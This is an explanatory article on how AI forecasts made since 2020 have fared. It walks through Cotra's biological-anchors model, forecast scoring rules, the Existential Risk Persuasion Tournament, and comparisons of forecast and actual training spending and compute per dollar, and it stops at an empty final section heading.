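# How AI forecasts made since 2020 have fared: compute, trend and economic methods compared

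## What was forecast, and how a forecast can be scored

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, or have a stated effect on the economy, and how probable each date is. People have made such predictions since AI research began, mostly as informed guesses. Around 2020 several researchers, many of them at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, began to build models whose assumptions others could check. The best known is the biological-anchors model by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. In 2020 it gave a median date of about 2050 for "transformative AI". Enough time has passed to compare some parts of these forecasts with events, but not all.

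### Compute and scaling laws

Much of the subject involves computing power. Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Each arithmetic step is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total is the model's training compute. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for each token of text, where a token is a word or part of one. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

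GPT-3 was the state of the art when the first of these forecasts appeared. It wrote fluent paragraphs and picked up simple tasks from a few examples in its prompt. It added two-digit numbers reliably but got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right.

Regularities known as scaling laws were the reason to expect more from larger models. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute rises, by roughly a tenth for every tenfold increase, provided the model and its training data grow in step. Later work changed the recommended balance between model size and data but kept the general pattern. A scaling law gives a larger model's prediction error but not what the model will be able to do, so a forecaster who wants to know when AI will write software or prove theorems has to add a further assumption.

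Algorithms improve as well as hardware, so reaching the same performance takes less computation over time. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If the methods of a later year need a tenth of the computation that 2020 methods needed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in that year counts as 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms.

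### Four kinds of forecast

A compute-requirements forecast estimates how much training compute a very capable system would need, and then the year in which somebody could afford it. The leading example, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, July 2020), bases its estimates of the requirement on biological quantities such as the computation done by the human brain. The research organisation Epoch AI describes the approach as treating compute as the main bottleneck to progress, so that compute, which is measurable, can stand in for the vaguer notion of progress.

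Other forecasters work from measured performance, such as scores on a fixed set of test problems or the length of tasks a system can complete. In 2021 a group of forecasters estimated how well the best model would do by June 2022 on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected 12.7% correct, and many of them thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Because the forecast gave a number and a date, anyone could check it a year later.

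Forecasts from growth economics draw on a much longer record. In June 2020 David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, published *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which fits a statistical model to estimates of world output over some twelve thousand years and uses no measurements of AI. Growth has sped up over that span, and the fitted curve, if extended, goes to infinity at a median date of 2047. Nobody expects infinite output, so the result is better read as evidence that very rapid growth would be consistent with the historical record.

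Written scenarios are the fourth form. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year narrative of 2022 to 2026 that describes what AI systems do, how companies use them and the political response. Such scenarios contain many checkable statements but usually no probabilities, and with so many details, at least one is almost certain to be wrong. Anyone grading one must first decide which sentences count as predictions, and fair-minded readers may disagree about that.

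Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments do not quite belong in this list because they record what people conclude from whatever evidence they find persuasive, which may include any of the four.

### What "transformative AI" means

Cotra defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. World output grew by perhaps 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold rise, so the working definition is software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster than it does now. Cotra told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the economy now doubles about every 25 years and would double every two and a half years with transformative AI. Annual growth would rise from 2–3% to 20–30%. The definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable.

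This is a very high bar. A system could do most of the work of programmers, pass every professional examination and change the daily life of a billion people, and still fall far short of it. Cotra told Filan that the definition deliberately leaves out what the software looks like, to avoid arguments about whether it is a single program or has feelings, but conceded that this makes the definition less concrete. Critics add that one could argue existing software has already had an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, since world output grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020 as computers spread through the economy. Conversely, a world in which AI systems made most important decisions while output grew by 1% a year would not meet the definition, though few people would call it untransformed.

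Forecasts give earlier dates when they define the AI in question less strictly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster believes affordable effective compute rises tenfold every two years, transformative AI in Cotra's sense needs 10³⁰ FLOP, and a system able to do most office work needs 10²⁸. The second system then becomes affordable four years before the first. If the forecaster is asked about "transformative AI" one year and "human-level AI" the next, and takes the latter to mean the office-work system, the forecast date moves four years earlier with no change in beliefs about the technology.

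Real forecasters show much larger gaps. In 2022, superforecasters, people selected for an excellent record on short-range questions, gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. The question set no condition about economic growth. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, sets out two stricter definitions used in a follow-up survey of the same group. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation, and the median chance of it by 2070 was 13%. Transformative AI meant a year in which world output exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%, and the median chance was 3.75%. Most of the fall from 50% reflects beliefs about how inventions spread and what limits growth, so the 3.75% figure doesn't show when the group expects machines to be able to do difficult things.

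Wording alone can have a similar effect. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute the 69-year gap to the extra time that economic deployment takes. This is doubtful, since respondents were told in both cases to think about feasibility, not adoption, and a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. The gap looks more like a sign that many respondents had no settled view of when either would be feasible.

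### What can be checked by 2026

A forecasting question resolves when its date has passed and the outcome is known under criteria written in advance. If the question was whether something would happen, the scorer looks up the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If it asked for a quantity, forecasters commonly give a range of values, such as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The scorer then checks where the outcome fell in that range. One outcome above the 95th percentile doesn't on its own show that a forecast was bad, since this should happen about one time in twenty. If it happens on several unrelated questions, the forecaster was overconfident.

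Long-range models also contain inputs that can be checked early. Cotra's model uses yearly rates of change in the price of computation, spending on training and the efficiency of algorithms. Small errors in these rates soon become large ones. If a forecaster expects a quantity to double every two years and it doubles every year, the forecast is too low by a factor of eight after six years.

The median of 2050 is a claim that arrival is equally likely before and after that year, and nothing that happened by December 2026 can confirm or refute it. The years already past provide only a little evidence. Suppose one forecaster with a median of 2050 gave 5% to arrival by the end of 2026, and another with a median of 2035 gave 15%. Growth has not risen tenfold, so both gave most of their probability to what happened, 95% and 85% respectively. The ratio is 1.12, which is very weak evidence for the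 later date. Arrival in 2030 would count much more heavily against the 2050 forecast, but it would still be a single event, to which that forecaster had presumably given some probability.

As Hadshar explains, Cotra's model estimates the probability that the necessary compute is attainable by a given year, and Cotra used this as a proxy for the arrival of the technology. Cotra told Filan that the true date might be earlier, if a collection of specialised systems changed the economy before any single model could, or later, if suitable training data or environments were lacking. A forecaster could therefore get every yearly rate right and still get the date wrong. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can check calibration, meaning whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

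### Scoring a probability

Forecasts on yes-or-no questions have two standard scores, and lower is better for both in the form used here. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score, or log score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

If two forecasters give probabilities of 10% and 25% to an event that then occurs, their Brier scores are (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 and (1 − 0.25)² = 0.56, and their log scores are 2.30 and 1.39. The table also shows their scores if the event had not occurred, and the scores of a third forecaster who always answers 50%.

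| Probability given | Brier, event happened | Log, event happened | Brier, event did not happen | Log, event did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 1.39 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The forecaster at 25% did better on both measures, but both forecasters did worse than if they had said 50%. The measures differ mainly in how they penalize near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. A Brier score in this form cannot exceed 1, whereas the log score grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

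Both are proper scores, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at p = q and gets worse as p moves away from q in either direction.

A single event is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Over many similar questions, a forecast of 25% gets a better Brier score than one of 10% only if such events happen more than 17.5% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability close to 10%, and domain experts one close to 25%, to what AI systems later achieved on four tests. But these four questions about AI progress are not independent trials, because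 a single misjudgement about the general pace of the field would spoil the forecasts on all of them.

Raw scores need a point of comparison too. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a 2018–2019 tournament on AI questions in which the forecasting site Metaculus recorded an average Brier score of 0.146, with many questions still open. That is better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%. But if only 18% of the events happened, someone who knew only that rate and always answered 18% would have done about as well. A more demanding test is to compare forecasters with a mechanical rule, such as "nothing will change" or "the present trend will continue".

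### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest body of scored forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also lists 88 superforecasters as answering the AI questions in the same article, so the two totals are probably swapped. Around 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The superforecasters had earned that title on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions in earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues. The organisers also collected forecasts from members of the public for comparison.

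Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise their answers.
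3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which argued the questions out and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of the other teams and made final changes.

At every stage, participants wrote down their forecasts and their reasons, producing more than five million words in all. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to human extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much, despite four months of discussion and rewards for persuasive argument.

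*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions resolving in 2024 or 2030, to be awarded after those dates. For later questions, such as those about 2100, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what other experts and superforecasters will say and are rewarded for coming close. Superforecasters did better at this, but Hadshar points out that their lead came from predicting one another. They are a small social group who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so the result may have little to do with foresight.

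By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some accounts put the total at 59, probably because they count a question with several dates once. Participants could not change their answers after 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than the public. Individual participants failed to beat either of two mechanical rules, assuming no change and extrapolating the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not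 enough to beat extrapolation. The institute also found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the risks facing humanity by 2100, so the scores so far are almost no help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

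## How the biological-anchors model turns computing power into a date

Cotra built the biological-anchors model to estimate the year in which some AI project could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning a single system that would amount to transformative AI when run in many copies. The calculation starts with a probability distribution over the training compute such a model would need using only the algorithms of 2020. It then projects how much computation a developer could buy in later years and how far better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. When she released the draft, Cotra wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that most of her work so far had gone into the structure.

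### From the brain to a training run

Three of the six anchors, which Cotra calls the neural-network anchors, use the same method and together carry 65% of the weight. For these, Cotra takes the brain's rate of computation as a guide to how powerful the model must be, then uses the behaviour of existing neural networks to estimate how much training it would need.

The first step is a rough conversion of the brain's activity into floating-point operations (FLOP). A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes 0.1 to 2 signals per second. Nobody knows how many floating-point operations one signal is equivalent to. Cotra's central estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, with wide uncertainty on both sides.

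She then multiplies by ten, on the view that the network designs of 2020 were less efficient than the brain. This factor is a judgement, based partly on a brief comparison by the researcher Paul Christiano of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the artificial versions tended to use ten to a thousand times as much energy. Multiplying by ten gives 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much as a person would in one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time.

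The second step is to estimate the size of the model. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each output. Human speaking, reading and reaction speeds suggest that a model would need to produce 0.1 to 10 outputs a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra centres the estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has and slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

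Cotra next estimates the amount of training data, assuming that the number of examples grows as a power of the parameter count, with a central exponent of 0.8. A model ten times larger then needs about six times as many examples. Each example also takes about ten times as much computation to process, so the training compute rises about 63-fold. An error in the estimate of brain computation therefore counts almost twice, because it affects both the computation per example and the number of examples.

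The full formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, K and α are the constants of the scaling law, and H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that each training example lasts. For the middle one of the three anchors, F is 10¹⁶ and H is about 32,000 seconds, or 8.8 hours. The median requirement in the report is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which implies around 10¹⁴ training examples, or one for every three parameters.

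### Effective horizon length

H, the horizon, is the least certain number in the formula. It measures how much experience a model must process in training before it is possible to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at every word, so its horizon is about a second. If the only feedback were whether a company run by the model had made money, the horizon could be years. The formula multiplies everything else by H, so a horizon a thousand times longer means a thousand times more compute. Cotra considered every value from one second to several years plausible.

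The argument for a long horizon starts from how poorly neural networks learn compared with people. By Cotra's estimate, GPT-3 had processed the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading, yet it was much less useful than a person in virtually every job that involves language. She argued that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a human does. Nobody seemed close to writing a training algorithm that efficient, so training would have to produce a model that learns efficiently itself, which researchers call meta-learning. Natural selection shaped the human ability to learn over many generations, each lasting months or years. The default guess is therefore that finding out which of two models learns better also takes months or years of experience.

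The horizon might turn out shorter for several reasons. Human raters can reward intermediate steps that usually lead to good results. Long decisions can sometimes be built from short steps of reasoning, and skills learned on small problems may carry over to large ones. Cotra gives the example of OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but the system reached a high standard with a horizon of only two minutes, because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

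Most real tasks mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. Suppose a fixed share of the training data goes to one-second skills, the same share of what remains goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to skills that take a billion seconds. In Cotra's calculation, a share of 80% gives an average horizon of 15 minutes, while 20% gives 4.4 years. No evidence available in 2020 could have shown which was closer to the truth.

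Cotra dealt with this by splitting the range into three bands, each covering a factor of a thousand:

- **Short:** 1 second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds.
- **Medium:** 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks, with a median of 8.8 hours.
- **Long:** 1.7 weeks to 32 years, with a median of about a year. The report prints 8.8 hours as the lower end of this band, evidently a slip.

She thought short-horizon training was already enough to automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work, including customer service and routine programming, but it was an open question whether it could produce something transformative. Later experiments on game-playing systems gave some support to treating horizon length as a multiplier. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* (2023) reported that compute requirements in those experiments followed a power law in model size with a similar exponent, and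 that the multiplier varied greatly between environments.

### The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors

The lifetime anchor assumes that machines learn about as efficiently as children. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Cotra multiplied the figure by a thousand, to 10²⁷ FLOP, largely because existing systems needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 had trained on about 100 human lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar on some 10,000 lifetimes of play.

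At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation done by the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared. She did not lower this total, although she thought researchers could improve on natural selection in fairly obvious ways, such as using smaller populations.

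The genome anchor uses the same formula as the neural-network anchors but replaces the parameter count with the size of the human genome, 750 million bytes. Evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains, so a training process might do the same. The anchor assumes a long horizon, between one and 32 years. Cotra doubted that researchers could design so compact a system. Her test case was a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Training one in 2020 would have cost around $200 million by the neural-network method, but a few million dollars if a genome's worth of parameters were enough. Several groups had tried to build such a model and none had succeeded, which counted against the lower figure.

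### Weighting the anchors

Before combining the anchors, Cotra reduced the probability of very low compute requirements. AlphaStar's final training run used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much computation were enough for a transformative model, some company would presumably have trained one already. She therefore gave no probability to values below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The lifetime anchor's median moved to 10²⁸ FLOP, while the other anchors hardly changed.

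| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain power, feedback within minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain power, genome-sized parameter count | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain power, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
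| Neural network, long horizon | Brain power, feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems in human ancestry | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than all of these | None | None | 10% |

These figures come from the July 2020 draft, and later summaries do not always match it. For example, Epoch AI weights the short-horizon anchor at 15% and the long-horizon anchor at 20%, with medians of 10³² and 10³⁷.

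Each weight is the probability that the anchor describes the way to train a transformative model with the least computation. Cotra started with the largest requirement, putting 90% on evolution's total or less being enough, and then put 80% on the long-horizon requirement or less. She regarded the long-horizon anchor as a "naive default" that was probably conservative. She gave the medium-horizon anchor the largest weight because she found it easier to believe that clever training methods would shorten the horizon by a factor of a few hundred than by a factor of several hundred thousand.

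Cotra assigned the last 10% to the possibility that transformative AI would require more computation than the evolution anchor, and for the forecast she assumed that it would then not arrive this century. She wrote that 25% would also be defensible, but that she could not see how anyone would defend 50%. Her main reason was that machine learning had already done far better than evolution on some tasks. The whole AlphaStar run used less computation than she attributed to one second of evolutionary history, and at evolution's rate of progress AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish.

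The anchors' median estimates of the computation needed for training differ by thirteen orders of magnitude. Matthew Barnett, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), puts the width of the combined distribution at more than twenty orders of magnitude. Because the distribution is so wide, the probability that transformative AI has arrived rises slowly over decades, and there is no single year in which its arrival becomes likely.

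### Three trends

The second half of the model has three inputs that change over time. Each grows at a roughly constant rate at first, then levels off as it approaches a ceiling. The projections start in 2025 because Cotra expected developers to scale up their training runs very quickly until then and more slowly afterwards. Barnett notes that Cotra said she had spent relatively little time on these three inputs.

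Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given result every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. OpenAI had measured a halving every 16 months on a standard image-recognition test. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers had worked directly on reducing the compute needed for that test, and nobody could yet do the same for a transformative model. She caps the total gain at one to five orders of magnitude, with higher caps for the anchors that start with higher compute requirements.

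A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and the amount doubles every two and a half years. The ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, about two and a half million times the 2025 amount.

**Willingness to spend.** In the model, the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, a thousand times as much as AlphaStar. The cost then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the yearly output of the world's largest economy, which grows by 3% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts this limit at $233 billion for the United States in 2021. Cotra derived the limit from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggested that a government might spend about 0.75% of national output each year for four years. She raised that to 1% for five years, or 5% of one year's output, and assumed that the final training run would account for a fifth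 of that.

Cotra stated each of these assumptions as a number, so anyone could replace it and run the model again.

### The affordability condition

A project can afford a transformative model in a given year if

spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ 2020 requirement ÷ algorithmic gain

The left side is the computation that the best-funded project could buy in a given year, and the right side is the computation it would need with that year's algorithms. Moving the algorithmic gain to the left turns that side into effective compute, so the condition is met when effective compute reaches the 2020 requirement.

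For each year, the model uses a single value for spending and for the price of computation, but a distribution for the amount of computation required. The probability it assigns to that year is the share of the distribution in which the spending is enough to buy the required computation.

The example below uses the medium-horizon anchor at its median, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and assumes that algorithms halve the requirement every three years from 2025. It also assumes constant growth that stops suddenly at the spending limit, whereas Cotra's growth flattens gradually.

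| | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Spending on one run | $181 billion | $549 billion (at the limit) |
| Affordable FLOP | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 2.2 × 10³² |
| Algorithmic gain since 2025 | 32 | 320 |
| Required FLOP | 9.4 × 10³² | 9.3 × 10³¹ |
| Affordable ÷ required | 0.005 | 2.4 |

In 2040 the best-funded project has 1/200 of the computing power it needs. It first has enough in 2049, and by 2050 it has more than twice what it needs. If algorithmic gains counted from 2020 instead of 2025, it would first have enough in 2047.

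The same arithmetic gives 2037 for the short-horizon anchor and 2064 for the long-horizon one. This calculation ignores the flattening, which would push the long-horizon date even later. Cotra could not rule out any of the three assumptions about feedback, and the choice among them moves the date by about 27 years.

Early in the forecast, higher spending raises effective compute more than the other two inputs do. Over ten years, it multiplies effective compute by 32, compared with 16 for cheaper computation and 10 for better algorithms, giving a combined factor of about 5,000. In this example, spending reaches its limit in 2043 and then grows only as fast as the economy, by about a third per decade, which reduces the combined factor to around 200. Raising the compute requirement a thousandfold therefore delays the date by about eight years before the limit applies and by about thirteen years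 afterwards.

### The resulting dates

With all the anchors combined, the model gives the following probabilities that a transformative model will be affordable, according to Epoch AI's summary of the output:

| By the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | about 8% |
| 2031 | 10% |
| 2050 | about 47% |
| 2052 | 50% |
| 2100 | about 78% |

A straight line between the figures for 2031 and 2050 puts 2036 at close to 20%.

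The hand calculation gives a probability of about 50% for 2050. By that year, the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which have a combined weight of 35%, are mostly affordable. A little over half of the medium-horizon anchor is also affordable, which adds about 15 percentage points. The long-horizon and evolution anchors remain almost entirely unaffordable. Moving ten points of weight from the long-horizon to the short-horizon anchor would raise the 2050 probability by nearly ten points, even with every trend unchanged.

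These dates estimate when somebody could afford the final training run. Cotra wrote that transformative AI might come later if training data ran short, the system proved too unreliable to use, or regulation or some catastrophe held up research. It might also come earlier, through either a collection of specialised systems or a single model that is far better than people at some things and worse at others. Such a model could still transform the economy, and would cost less to train than one with a human range of abilities.

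Cotra expected the delays to matter most in the early years, when there would be little time to remove obstacles, and the cheaper routes to matter most in the later ones. On that view, the model's probabilities are somewhat too high for the 2020s and 2030s and too low for the end of the century. She guessed that the two effects roughly cancelled near the middle of the century, and rounded the model's 2052 to a median of 2050 for transformative AI itself. Changing the inputs within limits she considered reasonable moved the median to as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

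## Spending, chip prices and training compute: forecast against outcome

Enough has happened since 2020 to check the left side of Cotra's affordability condition, spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar. Her figures appear in a comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar (2023), *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. For 2025, her central figure was the model's $1 billion, and her conservative alternative was $300 million. Her price projection started at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and reached the model's 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025.

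Cotra's forecasts for 2025 together imply a largest training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest publicly known run, which produced xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is a very good result for a forecast made five years ahead, when GPT-3 had used less than a thousandth as much compute. It is harder to judge whether Cotra was also right about spending, because that depends on which costs are counted.

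### How researchers estimate the cost of a run

AI companies rarely disclose what a training run cost, so most published figures are outside estimates. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak is the manufacturer's rated speed for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

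Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 for an hour of H100-level computing in 2024. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, a dollar buys 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the computing used to train Grok 4 would cost about $700 million.

The estimate is sensitive to the assumed utilisation and chip price. For two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu use ranges of 15–35% for utilisation in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and $1.50 to $3 an hour for chips. Across these ranges, the cost varies by a factor of almost five. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers. Denain and Wu give 5–20% for it in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. xAI put an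 unusually large share of Grok 4's computation into this stage. If half of all the computation ran at 15% utilisation, the cost rises to about $1.3 billion. With 40% utilisation throughout and chips at $1.50 an hour, it falls to about $500 million.

Another method spreads the purchase price of the chips over their working life, counts the share used by the training run and adds the cost of electricity. This amortised cost is usually lower than the rental cost because it excludes the cloud provider's profit. Both estimates cover only the final run and exclude salaries, data and earlier experiments.

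### The costliest run, year by year

In the table, Cotra's figures for 2022 to 2024 assume steady growth between her estimates of $80 million and $1 billion. Her 2026 figure uses the model's two-year doubling time. The superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024 is their XPT forecast, and their figures for 2025 and 2026 use the growth rate implied by their forecast for 2050.

| End of | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Estimated cost of the largest known runs |
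|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20 million | | $4.6 million (GPT-3) |
| 2021 | $80 million | | about $10 million |
| 2022 | $150 million | | about $50 million (GPT-4) |
| 2023 | $280 million | | about $60 million |
| 2024 | $530 million | $35 million | at least $140 million (Grok-3, released February 2025) |
| 2025 | $1 billion | $38 million | $0.5–1.3 billion (Grok 4) |
| 2026 | $1.4 billion | $41 million | no larger run publicly known |

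Cotra's spending forecast was too high at first. GPT-3 cost less than a quarter of what she expected somebody to spend on a training run in 2020, and the shortfall was larger in 2021. She had argued that companies' unreleased models were probably two to eight times larger than AlphaStar, so a secret run may have come closer, but no run of around $80 million from that year is publicly known. By 2022 she thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was a little less likely, because a fall in the stock market had hit technology companies especially hard.

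Spending then caught up. The Grok-3 figure applies the $2 and 40% assumptions to 10²⁶ FLOP, which Epoch AI estimates Grok-3 was the first model to exceed. The range for Grok 4 includes the $1 billion Cotra forecast. But her figure is in 2020 dollars, equivalent to about $1.25 billion in 2025, so Grok 4 more likely cost somewhat less than she forecast. An error of less than about a factor of two is small for a model whose anchors differ by thirteen orders of magnitude.

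### What a dollar buys

In August 2022 Cotra concluded that her starting price had been wrong by nearly a factor of ten, for three reasons:

- Her reference chip was Nvidia's V100, which was already on its way out. Its successor, the A100, appeared in late 2020 and gave two to three times as much computation per dollar.
- She had used the public rental price of about $1 an hour, but large companies paid only a half or a third of that.
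- She had assumed that training achieved a third of the rated speed, and engineers had since raised this to about half.

If the first two factors are each 2.5, the correction is 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4. Cotra did not change the rate of improvement, so the figure for 2025 rose by the same factor, from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

Each correction sounds reasonable, but dividing the estimated compute of actual runs by their estimated cost gives results closer to her original numbers.

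| Run | Cotra's original FLOP per dollar | After the 2022 correction | Implied by estimates of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| GPT-4, 2022 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 9 × 10¹⁷ |

These comparisons are rough because the Grok 4 figure depends directly on the assumed rental price and utilisation, and a company that owns its chips may pay less. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast, would also double the computation per dollar. Even with both adjustments, the figures are unlikely to reach 3.8 × 10¹⁸.

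The correction to Cotra's forecast probably went too far when judged by how much training a dollar buys, which is the quantity her model requires. Epoch AI's hardware data do seem to favour the correction. In 2023 they put the best available chips at 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, and the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar concluded that Cotra's revised forecast was bound to prove closer than the tournament's. But that figure is based on the chips' listed speed and purchase price. It leaves out idle time and the building, networking and staff costs that a rental price has to cover.

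The rate of improvement she forecast has held up well. A doubling every two and a half years is growth of 1.32 times a year, close to Epoch AI's long-run estimate for hardware of 1.35 times, which has a 90% interval of 1.25 to 1.47. For the period since 2023, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 1.49 times a year after inflation. Performance per dollar barely moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell. Three years with one such jump are too short a record to show that the trend has sped up.

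### Why the tournament's forecasts were too low

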